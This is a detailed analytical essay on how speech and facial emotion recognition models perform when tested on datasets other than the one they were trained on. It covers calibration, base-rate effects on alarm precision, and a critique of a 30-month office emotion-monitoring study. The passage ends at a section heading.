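A speaker-independent test changes the people but keeps the microphone, the room, the sentences, the director and the rule for assigning labels. A cross-dataset test, which means training on one dataset and testing on another, changes all of these. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Chetia Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) used RAVDESS clips to train a small classifier on the output of each of eight speech networks. The classifiers averaged 82 percent accuracy on RAVDESS and 37 percent on CREMA-D, where guessing would have scored 20 percent.

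### What changes between datasets

The simplest difference between datasets is in how they were recorded. For example, angry clips in one corpus might average 70 decibels and neutral ones 60, so a model learns to label clips above 65 as anger. If the microphone in a second corpus is further away and every clip is 8 decibels quieter, angry clips average 62 decibels and the model labels most of them neutral, although a listener would hear the anger just as clearly. Testing on new speakers from the first corpus can't reveal this problem, because everyone in that corpus stood at the same distance from the microphone.

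The acting also differs between datasets. RAVDESS kept only the clearest takes, so a model trained on it has had few examples of the half-hearted sadness found in CREMA-D. Facial models have a similar problem. Many are trained on still photos, where an open mouth is associated with surprise, so they may misclassify an actor who is halfway through a word.

Labels can also mean different things in different datasets. *VoxEmo* catalogues 35 speech corpora. Of the 28 acted corpora, 24 are labelled only with the emotion the speaker intended, while all seven collections of broadcasts, podcasts and online media are labelled only with the emotion annotators perceived. A model that has learned to predict one kind of label perfectly will still make errors on the other where the two differ.

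### Matching the class lists

The categories differ as well, so researchers usually cut or merge them before comparing scores. Chetia Phukan and colleagues used five corpora and kept the five emotions common to all of them: anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. This makes the scores comparable, but it removes neutral, the category that listeners most often confuse with weak emotions. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell emotional speech from neutral speech. On a phone line where most callers are calm, a model limited to these five emotions would assign one of them to every caller.

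Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept only anger, happiness, neutral and sadness for the cross-corpus test in *EmoBox*. To reduce labelling errors, they also removed every clip whose label didn't match the prediction of another emotion model, emotion2vec. In an acted corpus, though, the label is the emotion the actor was told to perform, so a mismatch usually means that the performance was unclear. The filter therefore keeps only clips that at least one model already classifies correctly.

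Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested each face model only on the categories in its own training data. A model trained on DEFSS, which has no disgust or surprise images, chose among five categories, while a model trained on FER2013 chose among seven. Choosing among five is easier, and averaging over many datasets hides this difference in difficulty.

### Speech models on other corpora

The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight networks that Chetia Phukan and colleagues tested, and the average of all eight. Both columns in each pair use the same test corpus, so the difference between them is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained on a different corpus.

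| Network | CREMA-D, trained on CREMA-D (%) | CREMA-D, trained on RAVDESS (%) | RAVDESS, trained on RAVDESS (%) | RAVDESS, trained on CREMA-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRILLsson | 79.7 | 62.2 | 96.4 | 72.4 |
| Whisper | 71.1 | 38.8 | 79.7 | 64.6 |
| MMS | 76.5 | 35.3 | 77.1 | 38.5 |
| wav2vec2 | 69.2 | 20.6 | 71.9 | 26.6 |
| Average of all eight | 72.5 | 37.1 | 81.6 | 45.2 |

The drop probably overstates the effect of the new corpus. Chetia Phukan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping speakers separate between training and test folds, so the same-corpus scores may be higher partly because the test voices also appeared in training. A speaker-independent score on RAVDESS would be a fairer baseline.

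Each RAVDESS score also probably comes from only one of the five folds, which would give it a margin of error of about 6 points. The five emotions have 960 clips, or 192 per fold, and almost all of the scores are whole multiples of 1/192. An average over five folds would rarely produce that pattern. TRILLsson's 72.4 percent appears again, with the same F1 score, in the entry for training on the German corpus Emo-DB, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

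Language doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. TRILLsson reached 91 percent on German clips after training on a Greek corpus, compared with 62 percent when both corpora were English. Emo-DB, the German corpus, is an easier test than CREMA-D, which is hard even for people. On the same five emotions, CREMA-D's listeners as a panel averaged only 33 percent from sound alone. The comparison with models is rough because the listeners could also answer "neutral" and the models couldn't, but a model that scores 37 percent on CREMA-D may recognize the intended emotion about as well as people do.

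The best network in EmoBox was a large version of Whisper, a speech transcription model. When trained on some RAVDESS actors and tested on others, it scored 75.9 percent across all eight categories. Ma and colleagues also trained the networks on one of four corpora (RAVDESS, SAVEE, the acted conversations of IEMOCAP and the television dialogue of MELD) and tested them on another. Whisper averaged 46.9 percent over the 12 possible pairings of training and test corpus, although it had only four categories to choose from and the test clips were the filtered ones. Between RAVDESS and SAVEE, both clean studio recordings, it scored 67 percent in one direction and 50 percent in the other. The smallest version of wav2vec2 averaged 27.7 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

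Newer designs haven't solved the problem. *SETEAB* (2026) describes a speech model that beat three others across the same four corpora, but its average accuracy was 37.5 percent. The comparison doesn't include the large Whisper network.

Tawfik, Obeidat and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer in *FedEmoNet*, where they trained one model on Emo-DB and RAVDESS together and tested it on 1,488 clips from CREMA-D.

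| Test data | Test clips | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emo-DB | 107 | 99.1 |
| RAVDESS | 288 | 99.0 |
| CREMA-D, not used in training | 1,488 | 68.2 |

These numbers need caution because at least one RAVDESS actor must be in both the training and test sets, although Tawfik and colleagues write that none was. Each actor recorded 60 spoken clips, so a test set made of whole actors would have a multiple of 60 clips, such as 240 or 300. Theirs has 288, and the training set has the other 1,152. The test set is exactly a fifth of the corpus, as a random split would give.

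The 68.2 percent on CREMA-D is also surprisingly high. The best sound-only model in the previous section scored about the same after training on thousands of CREMA-D clips, while this model had trained on about 1,600 clips from 34 speakers. Tawfik and colleagues found that anger, happiness and sadness transferred better (71.9 percent) than neutral, disgust and fear (62.1 percent), which they attribute to the energy of the emotions. Sadness doesn't fit that explanation, since actors usually play it quietly.

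A small amount of data from the new setting can improve a model's performance. In *End-to-end transfer learning ... speech emotion recognition*, Tang, Kuppens and colleagues (2023) trained a network on English, German and Chinese corpora. They measured how much its features varied among clips of the same emotion, then gave less weight to those that varied most, as loudness might among angry clips. This handles only the kinds of variation that occur in the training data. Adding 160 seconds of speech in the target language, perhaps 50 short clips, raised the score on new speakers by up to 15.6 percent.

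### Face models on other datasets

In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three well-known networks on each of three collections of web photos and tested them on all three collections. Average accuracy was 71 percent on the collection used for training and 53 percent on the other two. The table gives accuracy for the best network, POSTER++, with macro-F1 in brackets.

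| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% (0.67) | 75% (0.63) | 54% (0.39) |
| RAF-DB | 49% (0.47) | 92% (0.87) | 52% (0.39) |
| ExpW | 42% (0.36) | 77% (0.59) | 73% (0.50) |

Jamróz and colleagues write that every model got worse on a different dataset, although POSTER++ trained on ExpW scored 73 percent on ExpW and 77 percent on RAF-DB. RAF-DB is an easier test, so the 77 percent should be compared with the 92 percent that the same network reached after training on RAF-DB. By that comparison, the model trained on ExpW lost 15 points.

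All three collections use the same seven categories and consist of ordinary photos from the web, so differences in categories or type of picture can't explain much of the loss in performance. Jamróz and colleagues attribute it to labelling conventions, and the errors suggest that different annotators drew the boundaries between emotions in different places. The network trained on RAF-DB often confused surprise with fear on AffectNet, and sadness with neutral and disgust. The one trained on ExpW, which has many neutral faces, predicted "neutral" too often.

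Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained two networks on each of 24 face datasets, five times each, and tested every trained model on all 24, for a total of 5,760 tests. They summarise the F1 scores in three measures. Local Similarity is the score on the training dataset, and Global Similarity is the average score on the other 23. Paired Similarity is the score on a test dataset divided by the score that models trained on that dataset get on it. In the table above, for example, POSTER++ trained on AffectNet would have a Paired Similarity to RAF-DB of 0.63/0.87 = 0.72.

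| Training dataset | How the images arose | Local Similarity | Global Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaFD | Posed in a studio | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| FACES | Posed in a studio | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| RAF-DB | Web photos | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| FER2013 | Web photos | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| AffectNet | Web photos | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 24 | Mixed | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A high score on a dataset's own test images is therefore a poor guide to how well a model trained on it will do on other datasets. FER2013 looks mediocre by Local Similarity but ranks second of 24 by Global Similarity, probably because its photos vary widely in lighting, angle and age. Its noisy labels evidently didn't cancel that advantage. Training on AffectNet gave higher scores on other datasets than on AffectNet itself, since many of the others contain clear, posed faces.

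The web collections may lead partly because they share pictures. Gaya-Morey and colleagues warn that the same photo may appear in several of them, because they draw on common sources. A model trained on FER2013 could then be tested on some of its own training images in another dataset.

### A commercial system and ready-made networks

*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* compares FaceReader 10, a commercial program from Noldus, with ready-made face networks and vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It tests them on intense posed expressions from ADFES and WSEFEP and on videos from RAVDESS and CREMA-D. The table gives accuracy in percent.

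| System | ADFES | WSEFEP | RAVDESS | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 10 | 98.7 | 96.2 | 36.8 | 14.9 |
| DAN, trained on AffectNet | 90.8 | 86.7 | 60.5 | 48.7 |
| DAN, trained on RAF-DB | 83.7 | 77.6 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| FaceLLM, a vision-language model for faces | 78.4 | 74.8 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

FaceReader's makers report 98.7 percent accuracy on ADFES, and the test confirmed that figure. Students who watched the ADFES videos recognised the emotions 81 percent of the time. The researchers describe only RAVDESS and CREMA-D as unseen by the software, so FaceReader's lead over the students may be partly due to earlier exposure to ADFES images.

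FaceReader's drop to 14.9 percent on CREMA-D is harder to interpret. The researchers call this worse than random guessing, which is true for guessing among CREMA-D's six emotions (16.7 percent). But FaceReader could also answer "surprise", and guessing among seven would score 14.3 percent. The result for happiness is stranger, because FaceReader's F1 was 27 percent while the other ten systems scored between 62 and 81 percent, and people recognise almost all of CREMA-D's happy faces.

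A processing fault could explain this. The researchers joined all the videos into one long file for FaceReader and used time stamps to match its output to clips. CREMA-D clips average 76 frames, so if the time stamps drifted by that much, each clip would get its neighbour's emotion. Running a few hundred clips separately would show whether this happened. Until then, the RAVDESS result is better evidence of how well FaceReader handles talking faces, although it came from the same procedure.

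The DAN scores don't have this problem, because the researchers ran DAN frame by frame. It scored 30 to 40 points lower on acted speech than on posed photos. Networks trained on the acted-speech datasets themselves have reached 79 percent on CREMA-D's silent video, 30 points more than DAN, so the faces contain information that DAN had not learned to use.

### Asking a general-purpose model to name the emotion

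Vision-language models and their speech equivalents need no emotion training. A researcher gives the model a picture or clip with a written question, called a prompt, and converts the reply into an emotion category. This adds two sources of error, the wording of the prompt and the conversion of the reply.

*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* used five prompts. One was "What emotion does the image evoke?" and others listed the seven allowed answers. PaliGemma 1's accuracy on RAVDESS ranged from 30 to 49 percent depending on the prompt. With one prompt, BLIP-2 scored exactly 17.08 percent on CREMA-D. Each emotion other than neutral makes up that share of the clips (1,271 of 7,442), so the model evidently gave the same answer every time. The published comparison uses each model's best prompt on each dataset, which favours the prompted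 models because a user wouldn't know in advance which wording works best.

The researchers used a list of synonyms to convert free-text answers into emotion labels. The list turns "bored", "confused" and "embarrassed" into neutral, "contempt" into disgust and "uncomfortable" into fear. A model that correctly described a bored face would therefore get credit only if the dataset's label was neutral.

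Different studies can give very different scores for the same model. *Facial-R1* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a general model, matched 61.1 percent of FER2013's labels without special training, compared with 69.8 percent for a model trained for the task. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 both scored below 25 percent over several face datasets, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 60 percent. Most of the GPT models' errors came from blurry images that they couldn't interpret. These low scores may therefore reflect image quality and how the models handle it more than their ability to recognise a clear expression.

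Speech models are at least as sensitive to the prompt. *VoxEmo* tested two of them, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, with prompts that asked for an emotion directly or first asked for a transcript, a description of the voice or an explanation. For Qwen2-Audio on TESS, the best and worst prompts differed by 49 points of macro-F1. Asking for a transcript first lowered its score on CREMA-D by 46.7 points. CREMA-D uses the same sentences for every emotion, so paying attention to the words can only mislead the model. Even with their best prompts, both models scored below EmoBox's trained classifiers on all 30 datasets the two studies share.

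Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. They gave five speech models clips from the CREMA-D and VESUS datasets, with four emotions to choose from. The models answered correctly 47.4 percent of the time. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations as they answered was correct 75.2 percent of the time, on speakers outside its training data. In the most extreme case, Phi-4-MM classified 27.9 percent of CREMA-D clips correctly, while the classifier reached 72.2 percent.

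Part of the loss came from a fixed bias toward certain answers. Peng and Nuchged corrected it by dividing the probability of each answer by its average over all the clips. Suppose a model gives neutral an average probability of 0.70 and each of the other three emotions 0.10. For one clip, it gives neutral 0.60 and sadness 0.30. The corrected values are 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and 0.30/0.10 = 3, so the answer changes from neutral to sadness. The correction needs no labels and improved accuracy for all five models on both corpora. But it assumes that the four emotions are equally common. Among real callers, most of whom may well be neutral, it would create false alarms.

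The classifier scored 75.2 percent when Peng and Nuchged tested it on the same corpus that its labelled training clips came from. The models had detected differences between the voices but hadn't learned which differences matched which labels in that corpus.

*EmoS* (2026) compares newer speech models with people on two emotion perception tasks. People scored about 83 percent on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.5 percent on the first and 54.0 on the second, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio scored 43.5 and 60.0. Guessing would score 29.0 and 25.5. After training with the EmoS method, a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, rose from 32.0 to 89.5 percent on the first task and from 40.0 to 71.0 on the second.

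### Whether scale has narrowed the gap

Larger networks transfer only slightly better. In EmoBox, the large version of WavLM has about three times as many parameters as the base version, but average cross-corpus accuracy rose only from 33 to 38 percent. For HuBERT, it rose from 35 to 38 percent. In the benchmark by Chetia Phukan and colleagues, training mattered more than size. TRILLsson, which has 63 million parameters, did far better than MMS, which has a billion, at transferring between CREMA-D and RAVDESS in both directions. Its makers trained TRILLsson to capture how people speak, while MMS learned from speech in more than a thousand languages.

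For faces, models can be compared directly on RAF-DB. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports scores on it for two general models, and *Facial-R1* reports one for GPT-4o.

| Model | Preparation | Accuracy on RAF-DB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | Trained on RAF-DB | 92 |
| POSTER++ | Trained on ExpW | 77 |
| POSTER++ | Trained on AffectNet | 75 |
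| GPT-4V | Prompt only | 75.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Prompt only | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 62.7 |

The best general model did about as well as a specialised network trained on a different dataset, which is impressive for a model with no emotion training. Neither came close to the network trained on RAF-DB's own labels. Some of the 15-point gap may reflect real skill at reading faces, but some must come from learning how RAF-DB's annotators separated fear from surprise, which general training would not teach.

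Even the general models' scores may be too high, because the models may have trained on the test data. *Reading Smiles* (2025) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the training data included public face datasets. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data does include IEMOCAP and MELD. The general models in these face and speech tests are mostly from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better. Testing them on newly recorded clips would show whether they do, without the risk that they had already learned the answers.

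## What an accuracy of 60 to 80 percent supports in use

A published accuracy of 70 percent was measured on a limited number of clips and people, with a mix of emotions that the dataset's creators chose. A user's clips will come from other people and usually have a very different mix of emotions.

### How exact the test score is

SAVEE has 120 clips per speaker. If a model matches the labels on 60 percent of one speaker's clips, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120) = 4.5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's accuracy on that speaker is therefore about 51 to 69 percent.

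That calculation assumes the clips are independent. But he recorded 15 sad clips, and if he plays sadness in a way that the model classifies as neutral, it will misclassify most of them. The real interval is therefore wider than 9 points either way.

The margin of error is much wider for speakers outside the dataset. In the audit by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, the wav2vec2 model averaged 58.75 percent accuracy on SAVEE's four male speakers, with a standard deviation of 11.15 points between them. The standard deviation would have been about 4.5 points if the four men had been equally easy to classify and their clips independent. Treating all 480 clips as independent gives a margin of 4.4 points around the average. Calculating the margin from the four speakers' scores gives about 18 points, or a range of 41 to 76 percent. For predicting accuracy on new men, the 480 clips provide about as much information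 as 78 independent ones.

The human benchmark has the same problem. CVSSP reports that SAVEE's listeners recognised 66.5 percent of the emotions from sound, plus or minus 2.5 points, counting ten listeners for each of four actors as 40 separate results. That margin is reasonable for other listeners hearing the same four men. For other speakers, the margin is nearly 15 points, based on the four actors' averages (53.2, 67.7, 71.2 and 73.7 percent). None of these margins accounts for wrong labels. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, for example, the score can be off by up to 10 points.

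### When the emotion is rare

If a model recognises 70 percent of the clips in each of seven categories and spreads its errors evenly over the other six, it will label 30/6 = 5 percent of the clips in each non-angry category as angry. As an anger detector, it therefore has 70 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate.

On a test set where one clip in seven is angry, as in TESS, 70 percent of its alarms are correct. Now put it on a phone line where 2 percent of the clips are angry. Out of 10,000 clips, it would produce these results:

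| | Detector reports anger | Detector reports no anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Not angry | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Only 140 of the 630 alarms (22 percent) are correct. The detector labels 6.3 percent of the clips as angry, over three times the true share of 2 percent. Its overall accuracy is 94.5 percent, lower than the 98 percent a program would get by never reporting anger.

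The precision fell from 70 to 22 percent, although the detector didn't change, because there are 49 non-angry clips for every angry one. The detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the non-angry clips, and these false alarms outnumber the 70 percent of angry clips it catches. For half of the alarms to be right, either 6.7 percent of the clips would have to be angry or the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.4 percent.

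Strong emotions are probably rare in most places where people want to install these systems. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), neutral dominated the classifier's output even in the most critical condition, when a pedestrian crossed the car's path. Test sets with equal numbers of each emotion are useful for comparing models, but they don't show what share of alarms would be correct in use.

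### One person once, one person over time, and a group

How much error a user can tolerate depends on what they want to know. Judging one person from one clip is hardest, because errors can't be averaged out over many clips. In the example, an anger alarm raises the probability that a caller is angry from 2 to 22 percent, so the caller is still much more likely not to be angry. I would accept that for choosing which calls a supervisor listens to, since the 630 flagged clips would include 140 of the 200 angry ones. It's nowhere near good enough for ending a call or adding a note to an employee's file.

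Two alarms in a row for the same person would raise the probability of anger to 80 percent if the errors were independent. The actual increase is smaller, because someone whose ordinary voice the model classifies as angry will trigger false alarms repeatedly.

Following one person over time avoids part of this problem, because the comparison is with the same voice or face. Suppose the detector has a false alarm rate of 20 percent for one employee and 2 percent for another, and both are angry 2 percent of the time. It will label the first employee angry 21 percent of the time and the second 3.4 percent. Comparing the two employees would be a mistake, but a rise in either one's figure could still reflect a real change, provided that the microphone, the software and the way they speak haven't changed.

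The reported rise in anger will be smaller than the true rise. With the original error rates, an increase in true anger from 2 to 10 percent moves the reported figure from 6.3 to 11.5 percent, about 5 points instead of 8. With 100 clips before and 100 after, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Detecting it with some confidence would take about 400 clips in each period, and more if neighbouring clips resemble each other.

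For a group, the user needs only the share of angry clips and doesn't care which clips they are. False alarms and misses can then partly cancel, and a correction can remove the rest if the error rates are known. The observed share of alarms is the recall times the true share, plus the false alarm rate times everything else. Specificity is the share of non-angry clips that the detector leaves alone, here 95 percent. Solving for the true share gives:

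true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013/0.65 = 2 percent, which is correct. The correction is meant to estimate the share of angry callers, so it doesn't identify which callers are angry.

The correction works only if the recall and specificity measured in the test still hold in the new data. The table shows what happens when they don't. In every row, the true share is 2 percent and the correction assumes 70 percent recall and 95 percent specificity.

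| Actual recall | Actual false alarm rate | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 2% | 3.4% | −2.5% |

When an emotion is rare, a large drop in recall changes the estimate of its share only slightly, while a false alarm rate that is 3 points off ruins the estimate. Changes of that size are quite likely, because the face models tested by Jamróz and colleagues lost about 17 points of accuracy on average when they were moved to another collection of web photos. A user can tell that a negative share is wrong, but a wrong estimate of 6.5 percent looks believable.

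The error rates can be measured again on clips from the new setting, but this takes many labels. If a researcher estimates the specificity from 200 non-angry clips, its margin of error alone moves the corrected share by about 4.6 points either way, which is too much for measuring a share of 2 percent. Reducing that to half a point would take around 17,000 non-angry clips. Labelling 500 random clips by hand would give the share to within about 1.2 points, without the classifier. The correction is more useful for common emotions, or for comparing many groups when there is good reason to think the error rates are the same in all of them.

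### What averaging removes

Companies that sell or use these systems often have thousands of frames per person. That much data doesn't necessarily make up for a mediocre classifier, but averaging the scores does reduce random errors. Suppose a model's anger score for one frame is typically off by 0.20 in either direction because of blur or a passing shadow. The average of 400 independent frames would typically be off by only 0.20/√400 = 0.01.

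If the model also treats this person's heavy eyebrows as a sign of anger and adds 0.13 to every frame's score, the average will still be 0.13 too high, whether it covers 400 frames or a million. Using more frames narrows the margin of error around the average without removing this bias.

Frames from one camera aren't independent. If the errors of any two frames have a correlation of 0.1, then 400 frames are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more frames can't raise that above ten. Averaging over many people works better because errors caused by individual features, such as the shape of someone's eyebrows, offset one another. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares, such as one caused by filming everyone from the ceiling.

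### Confidence scores and abstention

A classifier's scores can help users decide which answers to trust if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If half of a model's answers have a score of 0.9 and 70 percent of them are correct, and the other half have a score of 0.6 and 55 percent are correct, the gaps are 20 and 5 points and the expected calibration error is 12.5 points.

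Several papers from 2026 measured this for emotion models. *UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 977,270 examples of emotion tasks with general and emotion-specific models. Its tests include FER2013 and FER+ for faces, and CREMA-D and RAVDESS for speech. *Emotion as a Distribution* (Lin, Yang and Chen, 2026) used IEMOCAP speakers left out of training to test a model that takes in both voice and words. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested four public video models on DFEW, a set of film clips with ten votes each. Inoshita and Ueno tested their FER+ networks on damaged images and on RAF-DB.

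| Source | Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | UEmo-D1, faces | 66.8 | 3.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Eight other models, faces | 14.4–56.2 | 11.4–52.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | UEmo-D1, speech | 72.8 | 4.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Seven other models, speech | 19.0–54.4 | 12.9–47.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Voice and words, new speakers | 70.5 | 20 |
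| Wang and colleagues | Four public models, film clips | 69.3–76.0 | 9.4–15.8 |
| Inoshita and Ueno | One network, badly damaged images | 60.8 | 26.9 |
| Inoshita and Ueno | One network, RAF-DB | About 71 | 21.8 |

Most of these models are badly calibrated, and where the papers give the direction, they are overconfident. UEmo-D1 is an exception, but it trained on other examples from the same datasets, and the researchers adjusted its scores on similar data. A second pass through the training data raised its average calibration error over all tasks from 4.7 to 10.5 points and slightly lowered its accuracy. Despite its good calibration, UEmo-D1 still got a third of the faces wrong, though its scores gave a fair idea of how often to expect errors.

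Overconfidence is often easy to correct when labelled data from the same setting are available. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output for each category by a constant before converting it into a score. If the raw outputs for a clip are 4 for anger, 1 for sadness and 0 for each of two other emotions, the score for anger is 0.92. Dividing the outputs by 2.7, about the value that Lin and colleagues found on separate validation speakers, lowers that score to 0.56. Anger still has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. In their study, scaling reduced the calibration error on test speakers from 20 points to 2.

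This calibration doesn't necessarily hold when the data change. On the most damaged images, the network that Inoshita and Ueno had calibrated this way was still off by 15.1 points, slightly better than the 17.0 of five networks combined. A different mix of emotions is enough to spoil calibration, even if the recording quality is the same. If a score of 0.8 for anger is accurate where one clip in seven is angry, the same clip should score about 0.33 where 2 percent are.

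A model with usable scores can abstain, or give no answer, when it is unsure, which helps modestly. When Lin and colleagues dropped the 20 percent of clips on which their model's estimate of the speaker's state was most spread out, accuracy on the rest rose from 70.5 to 74.3 percent. This implies that the model was right on about 55 percent of the dropped clips, so it discarded more correct answers than wrong ones. Ranking the clips by the ordinary confidence score picked out errors better.

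Wang and colleagues combine estimates of how much people would disagree about a clip, how little evidence the model has, how much its answer varies between parts of the clip, and how poor the images are to judge which clips are safest to answer. As the model goes from answering only its safest clips to answering all of them, its error rate averages 10.8 percent. The most accurate public model in the comparison got 11.0 percent using only its own confidence. The extra signals therefore let a model with 71.8 percent accuracy match one with 76.0 percent, but the gain is not large for a user who could simply choose the better model. Their model's calibration error was 3.6 points, partly because they trained it on all ten votes instead of the winning label. The public models were well calibrated when annotators agreed and became more overconfident as disagreement grew.

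It is harder to abstain for the right reason, because a blurred photo and a clear photo of an ambiguous face both produce low confidence scores. A user might want to discard the blurred photo but report the ambiguous face as ambiguous. Inoshita and Ueno tried to separate the two by measuring how much five networks disagreed. When their system rejected 70 percent of the damaged images, it kept 18 percent of the ambiguous undamaged faces, compared with 9.8 percent for a single confidence score. They describe this as 1.8 times better, but the system still discarded more than four in five of the faces it was meant to keep.

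Abstention can distort group estimates. If 2 percent of clips are angry, and a model abstains on 5 percent of those but 30 percent of the others because quiet voices are harder to classify, anger will make up 2.7 percent of the remaining clips, even if the model labels all of them correctly.

### A classifier used on an office for 30 months

In *WELD*, Sun (2025) used a commercial face classifier to study the emotions of 49 employees at a Chinese technology company. Four ceiling cameras filmed an open-plan office from November 2021 to May 2024, and the software produced 733,780 sets of seven emotion scores. Sun combined these into valence, a measure of how pleasant an emotion is, in which happiness counts +1, sadness −1 and anger −0.5. The paper draws conclusions about how angry the staff looked, how they differed from one another, how the day of the week and time of day affected them, what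 a lockdown did, and who would leave the company. It is a good test case because Sun checks several of these conclusions and reports evidence against them.

The average anger score was 0.194, but it fell to 0.061 when Sun recalibrated the scores to fit two trained raters' labels for 1,000 random frames. The software's top category had matched the raters' labels on 88.2 percent of frames, but Sun averaged the scores, which were far too high for anger. Averaging scores gives the right share of each emotion only if the scores are calibrated for the people being measured.

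The hand-checked frames are good evidence that the scores are inflated, but the cause remains open. Sun attributes the inflation to training on Western faces, but the paper also describes the classifier as fine-tuned on Asian faces and has no comparison group. Sun also reports that the anger score is about four times the 0.05 share of anger in FER2013, but 14 percent of that dataset's images are labelled angry.

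Differences in average scores between people also can't be reliably read as differences in emotion. Average anger ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 between employees, and Sun notes that the high scorers tended to have downturned mouths or thick brows. Some of them had tens of thousands of frames, but averaging over that many did not remove the error. Sun takes people's similar rankings in the first and second halves of the study as strong evidence of stable dispositions, but stable facial features would produce the same result. The hand-checked frames can't show which explanation is right, because three people supplied 52 percent of all records. A random sample of 1,000 frames would include about 520 from those three people and only two or three from the typical employee.

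The weekend effect is better supported. Valence averaged −0.145 on weekdays and −0.082 at weekends, a difference of 0.062. If the same people are present on both kinds of day, any constant bias in how the model reads a person's face cancels out. Sun's 95 percent interval, 0.061 to 0.064, is far too narrow because it treats every frame as independent. The calculation also pools everyone's frames, so if employees with cheerful-looking faces worked more weekends, that alone could produce part of the difference. In a separate analysis that accounted for the person first, the day of the week still explained 3.3 percent of the daily variation, so there is probably some effect. A better estimate would calculate the difference for each employee and then average over employees.

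I would ignore Sun's description of the effect as a 43 percent improvement. That figure is 0.062 divided by 0.145, and the 0.145 depends on the inflated anger scores. If average anger were lowered to 0.061 and the difference added to neutral, weekday valence would be about −0.078, and the same 0.062 would be an 80 percent improvement.

The dip after lunch is more convincing, because Sun found it in 19 of 22 people, which is very unlikely by chance. But the scores could dip without a change in emotion. A tired face with half-closed eyes may look sad to the software, and lighting or chewing could also change with the hour. These are systematic errors that vary over the day, so comparing people with themselves doesn't remove them.

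Changes over months are even riskier to interpret, because the software changed too. The switch to a new version explained 7.6 percent of the variation in daily valence, more than twice as much as the day of the week. Sun's analysis entered the month before the version and credited any variation they shared to the month, so the software's real effect may be larger. A statistical search found one major break in the group's valence, on June 2, 2023, which Sun attributes to the upgrade. But Sun identifies the upgrade period with a gap in the data that began on July 8, five weeks later. Either the software changed earlier than the paper reports or something else caused the break.

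Sun's own checks do not support the claim that the 2022 Shanghai lockdown lowered valence. Valence was moderately lower in the two months after the lockdown began than in the two months before (p = 0.054), but Sun found no significant drop after allowing for the existing trend. Fake start dates also usually produced larger shifts than the real one. Sun still reports that the lockdown "polarises" the staff, with more anxious days and more joyful ones, but the test behind this claim treats each person's days as independent. They are not independent, because Sun estimates that negative states last 16 to 18 days at a time. The polarisation claim also needs to be checked against the existing trend and fake start dates.

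The prediction of who would leave the company fails most clearly. The best of three models, using data from each person's first 30 days, reached an AUC of 0.79, which is the probability that a randomly chosen leaver gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stayer (0.5 is chance). With only 27 people, 14 of whom left, the margin of error is about 0.17 even before allowing for the choice of the best model. Sun then repeated the analysis, accounting for how long each person had been observed. The share of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk left sooner was 0.52, so a manager who used these scores to guess which of two employees would leave first would have been right about as often as by chance.

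## From a recognised expression to a felt emotion

The raters who checked the software in the office study saw only faces, so their agreement with it doesn't show how the employees felt. The scores in the earlier sections have the same limit. They measure agreement with viewers, listeners or an actor's instructions, but a manager or doctor usually wants to know whether the person is angry.

Suppose people scowl in a quarter of their angry moments. A program that recognised every scowl would still miss three quarters of the anger, and one that recognised 70 percent of scowls would find about 18 percent of it (0.25 × 0.70). Both would also wrongly flag people as angry when they scowl for other reasons, such as squinting at a spreadsheet. So the usefulness of these systems depends partly on how often an emotion produces the expected face and how often that face appears without the emotion, neither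 of which better training data can change.

### How often angry people scowl

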